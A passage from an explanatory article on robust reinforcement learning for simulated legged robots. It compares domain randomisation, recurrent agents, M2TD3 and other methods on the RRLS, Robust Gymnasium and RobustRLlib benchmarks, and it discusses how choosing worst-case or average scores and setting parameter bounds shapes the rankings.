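| Walker2d | Average | 1,807 | 2,065 | 2,305 | 1,213 |
| | Worst tenth | 766 | 1,878 | 1,705 | 1,069 |

MRPO's published return for the worst tenth is higher than the recurrent agent's on all three robots, and more than twice as high on Walker2d. Even randomised PPO, which has no memory and gives difficult robots no special treatment, beats the recurrent agent on five of the six scores.

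MRPO must therefore have scored much lower in Ni et al.'s runs than in the original paper. Ni et al. used the published code with its default settings. Jiang and colleagues averaged their scores over 50 consecutive iterations after training had settled, and they may also have trained for longer. These differences make comparing the two papers imperfect, but the recurrent agent's superiority over MRPO depends on a rerun that did not match the original results.

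The recurrent agent needed fewer simulated steps than MRPO, but each step took longer. Ni and colleagues report that a million steps of HalfCheetah took 7 hours with their agent and 0.4 hours with MRPO. At those rates, 3 million recurrent steps would take 21 hours and 15 million MRPO steps would take 6. A recurrent agent is therefore more attractive when data is hard to collect, as on a real robot, than when the simulator is fast.

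Researchers continued to disagree about how well simple recurrent agents perform. *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* calls the claims in their favor controversial because the evidence was limited and earlier results suggested the opposite. It argues for combining the recurrent network with a hypernetwork.

### Later robots with memory

More recent work has added memory to walking robots, often with transformers, which can use many past observations directly instead of compressing them into one hidden state. *Generalized Locomotion in Out-of-distribution Conditions with Robust Transformer* (2025) describes a policy trained in only a handful of physical conditions and without sensor noise, and reports that it could still walk under various unseen physical and sensory conditions. The design also divides the robot's body into separate inputs and uses a form of dropout,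 so the transformer's memory may not fully explain the result.

*LocoFormer* (2025) uses a much longer memory. It trains one policy on many computer-generated robot bodies, with randomised mass and centre of mass, and keeps the memory from one trial to the next. The policy can often walk with an unfamiliar body within seconds, and in harder cases improves over several trials. This is the same basic idea as RL², which performed poorly in Packer et al.'s test. Long memory is more clearly useful here than on Hopper, because the agent has to discover what kind of body it has and can learn from earlier falls.

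*Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026) tests how much knowing the physical parameters helps a robot walk on narrow beams, separately from other information about how the robot moves. It compares policies that receive no information about the robot's mass distribution, an estimate of it, or the true values, each with and without a learned summary of the robot's dynamics.

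The summary improved performance in all three cases, even when the policy had the true values. With the summary, the policy that used estimates succeeded in 96.5 per cent of trials, and the one with true values in 97.8 per cent. These averages cover 49 combinations of beam width and payload, including some payloads heavier than in training. Without the summary, the policy with true values did worse with payloads of 10 to 12 kilograms, which were outside the training range, so again having the correct value did not guarantee that the policy could use it.

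A robot may need further training when conditions differ too much from those it was trained in. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a policy trained with ordinary randomisation failed in all five trials with a 15-kilogram payload and all five on an oiled surface. For each condition, the researchers collected about 30 minutes of data from the real robot, used it to adjust a learned model of the dynamics, and retrained the policy inside that model. The new policies succeeded in four of five trials with the payload and all five on oil. Packer et al.'s protocol would not allow this retraining.

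## Testing for the worst parameter setting: the RRLS and Robust Gymnasium suites

Most of the scores so far have been averages over many robots, and an average can hide a robot on which the policy nearly always fails. Ni et al.'s comparison with MRPO looked at the worst tenth of robots. A stricter test fixes a set *P* of allowed parameter values, runs the policy on a grid of settings that covers the set, and reports the lowest score:

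worst case = minimum of J(p) over all p in P

Here J(p) is again the expected return with parameters *p*, and the minimum is the limiting case of the CVaR.

### The mean and the minimum

Suppose two policies for a walking robot earn these returns on a grid of nine settings, with policy A's return first and policy B's second:

| Torso | Slippery floor | Normal floor | Rough floor |
|---|---|---|---|
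| Light | 2,900 / 2,100 | 3,200 / 2,300 | 3,100 / 2,300 |
| Default | 3,000 / 2,200 | 3,400 / 2,500 | 3,300 / 2,400 |
| Heavy | 600 / 1,700 | 2,800 / 2,200 | 2,900 / 2,100 |

Policy A has a mean of 2,800 and a minimum of 600, while Policy B has a mean of 2,200 and a minimum of 1,700. A is better in eight of the nine settings, but it probably falls over when the torso is heavy and the floor is slippery. A is the better choice if someone can pick the robot up again, but B may be better if a fall could injure a person.

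The worst-case ranking depends on a single cell, the heavy robot on the slippery floor. Without it, A's minimum would be 2,800 and B's 2,100, so A would score higher on both measures.

The worst case can be static, where an opponent chooses the parameters once and keeps them fixed for the episode, or dynamic, where the opponent can choose new ones at every time step. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, point out that most robust algorithms build on the dynamic version, although engineers usually care about the static one. For policies without memory, the two versions have the same solution if the opponent can choose the physics separately for every state and action. Mass doesn't meet this condition, because a torso that is heavy in mid-air is just as heavy on landing. Training against a torso whose weight keeps changing may therefore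 produce a more cautious policy than necessary.

### What RRLS varies

The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, or RRLS, applies the static test to six MuJoCo tasks. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, provide sets with one, two or three varying parameters for each task, except that the pendulum has at most two. These are the largest sets:

| Task | Parameter | Default | Allowed range |
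|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Torso mass | 0.33 | 0.1 to 3 |
| | Front left leg mass | 0.04 | 0.01 to 3 |
| | Front right leg mass | 0.06 | 0.01 to 3 |
| HalfCheetah | Friction | 0.4 | 0.1 to 4 |
| | Torso mass | 6.36 | 0.1 to 7 |
| | Back thigh mass | 1.53 | 0.1 to 3 |
| Hopper | Friction | 1.0 | 0.1 to 3 |
| | Torso mass | 3.53 | 0.1 to 3 |
| | Thigh mass | 3.93 | 0.1 to 4 |
| HumanoidStandup | Torso mass | 8.32 | 0.1 to 16 |
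| | Right foot mass | 1.77 | 0.1 to 5 |
| | Left thigh mass | 4.53 | 0.1 to 8 |
| Walker | Friction | 0.7 | 0.1 to 4 |
| | Torso mass | 3.53 | 0.1 to 5 |
| | Thigh mass | 3.93 | 0.1 to 6 |
| InvertedPendulum | Pole mass | 4.90 | 1 to 31 |
| | Cart mass | 9.42 | 1 to 11 |

The ranges are far wider than those of Packer and colleagues, who changed Hopper's torso mass by at most 50 per cent. Ant's front left leg can weigh 75 times its default. The range for Hopper's torso mass lies entirely below the default, so the test never includes the standard hopper.

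RRLS also has uncertainty sets modelled on RARL, which apply outside forces to the agent's body instead of altering it. Another option partly replaces the agent's action with an adversary's. The suite does not disturb observations or rewards.

### How the five methods trained

Zouitine and colleagues compared five methods on the three-parameter sets, leaving out the pendulum. All five build on TD3, with the same network sizes and 5 million training steps:

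- Plain TD3 trains on the default robot only.
- Domain randomisation trains TD3 on a new robot in each episode, with every value in the allowed ranges equally likely.
- RARL trains against an adversary that applies forces.
- NR-MDP trains against an adversary that alters the agent's actions.
- M2TD3 (max-min TD3) trains against an adversary that chooses the physical parameters.

M2TD3 gives the critic the physical parameters as an extra input, so the critic can estimate the return for any robot in the set. The adversary shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers this estimate most, and the policy then changes its actions to raise the estimate for those parameters. The policy receives only the state.

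Each method was trained with ten random seeds, and each policy was run for five episodes per setting. According to Zouitine and colleagues' code page, the suite divides each parameter's range into ten segments by default, which gives 1,000 settings for three parameters.

### Domain randomisation against the robust methods

These are the returns in the worst setting and on average over the grid:

| Task | Score | TD3 | Domain randomisation | M2TD3 | RARL | NR-MDP |
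|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Worst | −124 | 20 | 2,323 | 960 | −745 |
| | Average | 2,600 | 7,501 | 5,577 | 4,651 | 4,198 |
| HalfCheetah | Worst | −546 | 2,211 | 2,032 | −212 | −819 |
| | Average | 2,351 | 6,170 | 4,001 | 207 | 1,389 |
| Hopper | Worst | 69 | 245 | 274 | 170 | 6 |
| | Average | 733 | 1,688 | 1,193 | 276 | 340 |
| HumanoidStandup | Worst | 64,577 | 64,887 | 71,901 | 67,822 | 48,318 |
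| | Average | 100,533 | 110,940 | 109,598 | 104,765 | 92,972 |
| Walker | Worst | 114 | 1,318 | 2,214 | 360 | 16 |
| | Average | 2,965 | 4,611 | 4,311 | 2,493 | 1,501 |

Domain randomisation has the highest average on all five tasks. Its lead over M2TD3 is many standard errors on Ant and HalfCheetah and more than four on Hopper, but on the other two tasks it is small enough to be due to chance.

M2TD3 has the highest worst-case score on four tasks, but only its lead on Ant is clear. On Walker, it leads domain randomisation by 896, with a standard error of about 490. On Hopper and HumanoidStandup, its lead is smaller than the standard error. The Ant results resemble the invented grid because domain randomisation scores about 1,900 more on average but almost nothing in at least one setting.

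On HalfCheetah, domain randomisation matched M2TD3 even in the worst case. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that this robot is naturally well balanced, so it has little need for a cautious policy. Tanabe, Sato and colleagues (2022), who introduced M2TD3 in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method*, also found that domain randomisation sometimes won on the worst case, in tasks where performance varied little across the parameter settings. They suspect that training against an adversary is a harder optimisation problem. This seems the better explanation for RRLS, because performance on HalfCheetah varied a great deal, with the domain-randomised policy's return falling from 6,170 on average to 2,211 in the worst setting.

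RRLS also compares RARL with domain randomisation, which the original RARL experiments did not. Domain randomisation beats RARL on average on every task, and in the worst case on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. (The paper's text gives the opposite worst-case result, but its normalised and raw scores both agree with the table above.) RARL's average is also below plain TD3's on those three tasks. However, the comparison favours domain randomisation, because its agents trained on exactly the ranges used in the test, while RARL's agents trained against forces on an unaltered body.

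When Packer et al. trained their "vanilla" algorithms on the random version of a task, they were also using domain randomisation. RRLS therefore supports a narrower form of their 2018 finding, that a standard algorithm trained on varied robots is hard to beat on average and that purpose-built methods beat it only sometimes in the worst case. RRLS did not include EPOpt or RL², the two purpose-built methods that Packer et al. tested. Domain randomisation and M2TD3 both trained on the test ranges, so the comparison between them tests interpolation.

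### Finding the worst setting

A policy's lowest average return across settings is harder to measure than its mean return. Suppose its true average return is 3,000 in all 1,000 settings, with a standard deviation of 500 between episodes. With five episodes per setting, the lowest measured average would typically be about 2,280, even though the true minimum is 3,000. The error is larger for policies whose returns vary more between episodes. Rerunning the worst few settings with new episodes would largely remove it.

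The size of the grid is a bigger obstacle. RRLS lets users change 13 masses on Ant, so testing ten values of each would require ten trillion settings. Sampling settings at random avoids testing the whole grid but can miss rare failures. If a policy fails in one thousandth of the settings, a test of 1,000 random ones has a 37 per cent chance of finding no failures.

Another option is to search for bad settings. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson do this during training with a method called IWOCS (Incremental Worst-Case Search):

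1. Train on one setting and keep the resulting estimates of how much return each action leads to.
2. Search for the setting in which the current policy does worst.
3. Train on that setting as well, and keep those estimates too.
4. Rate each action by its lowest estimate over the settings found so far, and choose the action with the highest rating.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the worst setting is no worse than the estimates predicted.

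Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson report results competitive with the leading robust methods. The search replaces the grid, but it can stop too early if it misses the worst setting.

### Who sets the bounds

Even a perfect search finds only the worst setting that the designer has allowed. In the cart example, a motor of strength *k* under the rule a = −g·x leaves a share |1 − k·g| of the error after one step. If *k* can lie anywhere between a minimum and a maximum, the largest share occurs at one of the two ends. It is smallest when both ends leave equal shares, which gives

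g = 2 / (k_min + k_max)

The bounds then determine both the best rule and its score:

| Allowed motor strengths | Best g | Largest share of error left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 to 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0 to 1.5 | anything from 0 to 1.33 | 1 |

In the first row, the best rule for the worst case is a = −x, which is also the rule tuned to the normal motor. Averaging over the two end values gave a gentler rule, a = −0.8x, so optimizing for the worst case does not always produce a more cautious policy.

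The last row includes a dead motor, which no policy can use, so a sensible rule and one that never pushes get the same worst-case score. More generally, no policy's worst-case score can exceed what a specialist could score in the hardest setting, so including one robot that cannot do the task limits every method to a low worst-case score.

This may have happened with Hopper in RRLS. The robot earns about 1 point per step for staying upright, so M2TD3's worst-case return of 274 probably means the robot fell within the first 300 of 1,000 steps. No other method did better. Training a specialist on the worst setting would show whether the task is possible there, but RRLS doesn't report this test.

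Some of the allowed robots are also implausible. An ant in the set can have a torso of 0.1 and a front leg of 3, and nine tenths of the range for the front left leg is more than seven times its default. M2TD3's only clear worst-case win was on this task. The average has the same weakness, because it counts such robots as much as ordinary ones. *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly criticizes worst-case methods whose sets allow a drone to jump to any position in a single step, arguing that a few such outliers can significantly degrade the trained policy.

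### Robust Gymnasium: more kinds of disturbance

RRLS covers few tasks and almost only changes to the physics. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, built a broader suite with more than 60 tasks, including walking robots, robot arms, a humanoid and teams of agents. A disturbance can affect four things:

- the state that the agent observes, for example through sensor noise
- the reward that it observes
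- the action that reaches the robot
- the environment, including gravity, wind and the robot's shape.

Disturbances can be random or adversarial, and they can act at every step, once per episode or at intervals. One unusual adversary is a large language model, which receives the robot's state and reward and returns a slightly false state. On Ant, these false states reduced PPO's reward more than random noise from the same range did.

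For Ant, the suite can draw gravity from 9.81 (the normal value) to 19.82 and wind from 0.8 to 1.2 at the start, or vary both in a wave during training. Hopper's torso length varies from 0.3 to 0.5 and its foot length from 0.29 to 0.49.

Gu and colleagues tested ten algorithms, using three seeds for single agents and five for teams. They published learning curves but no table of average and worst-case returns. PPO's performance on HalfCheetah fell quickly as they added more noise to its observations or actions, especially if it had trained without noise. They also tested RSC, a method that trains on altered copies of its experience. On two robot-arm tasks, it was more robust than two other methods when features of the scene changed together.

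The experiments provide little evidence about Packer et al.'s main finding. Gu and colleagues tested only one algorithm, OMPO, under changed gravity, wind and body shape, and its performance declined significantly. They did not include domain randomisation as a baseline or search a grid for the worst case.

### A larger comparison in 2026

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison so far in *RobustRLlib*, collecting 17 robust methods and testing them under 273 disturbance settings. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, they scaled gravity, body shape or motor strength, one at a time, by up to 40 per cent in either direction. They trained each method with five seeds and ran 20 episodes in each setting.

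This design covers mixed cases that Packer and colleagues left out. It also tests extrapolation, because the domain-randomised policies trained on changes of at most 10 per cent and three of the four test levels were outside that range.

SAC with domain randomisation did best among the online methods, which learn by interacting with the simulator, when the dynamics changed. It also did best in separate tests on Hopper when actions or observations arrived late. A method that trains against false observations did best when observations or actions were disturbed.

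SAC itself may account for part of this lead, since RARL used PPO or TRPO, and SAC-type algorithms generally scored higher on the walking tasks. Chen and colleagues also compared each method with its own base algorithm, on a scale where 0 is roughly the score of a random policy and 100 that of a strong one. The group containing RARL and domain randomisation gained 6.6 points (95 per cent interval 3.8 to 9.6), but that figure does not separate the two.

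Taken together, the robust methods, including those that learn from fixed datasets, scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones at the mildest level of change and 5.1 points higher at the strongest. Both groups' scores fell as the changes grew. These scores are averages over settings, so RobustRLlib does not replace RRLS as a test of the worst case.

In a test with a robot arm opening a drawer, domain-randomised PPO matched the best method, SPiDR, with a success rate of 99.6 per cent outside the training ranges. But PPO exceeded the limit on joint strain in every episode, while SPiDR stayed within it in 84 per cent. SPiDR also trains on randomised physics, but adds a penalty for strain that PPO did not have. PPO's violations therefore reflect the missing penalty more than a failure of randomisation, which does not enforce limits left out of the reward.

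The recent paper *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, however, reports that its method, trained only on default physics, beat both domain randomisation and M2TD3 in most of the environments it tested.

The result also depends on how widely the robot's parameters vary during training. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compares training without randomisation to training with four increasingly wide ranges, using 15 fixed test environments. When the test robots were close to the default, narrow randomisation often helped, and widening the range could reduce the gain. When they were further from the default, the two widest ranges covered the test settings but did not consistently beat the narrower ones. A policy trained on a wider range gets less practice with each kind of robot and has a harder problem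 to learn.

For tasks that need precision, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the real robot first and randomising only around the remaining uncertainty. It also advises testing on parameter settings not used in training. The same measurements could set the bounds of a worst-case test, which would then exclude robots that could not be built.
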